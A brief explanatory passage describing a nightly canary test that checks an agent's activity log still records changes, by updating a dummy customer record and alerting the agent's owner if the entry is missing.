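A log with no new entries may mean that nothing happened or that the logging has failed. A scheduled test can show which. Every night, the workflow can update a dummy customer record, and a separate program can check that the log contains the update. If the entry is missing, the program can alert the agent's owner.
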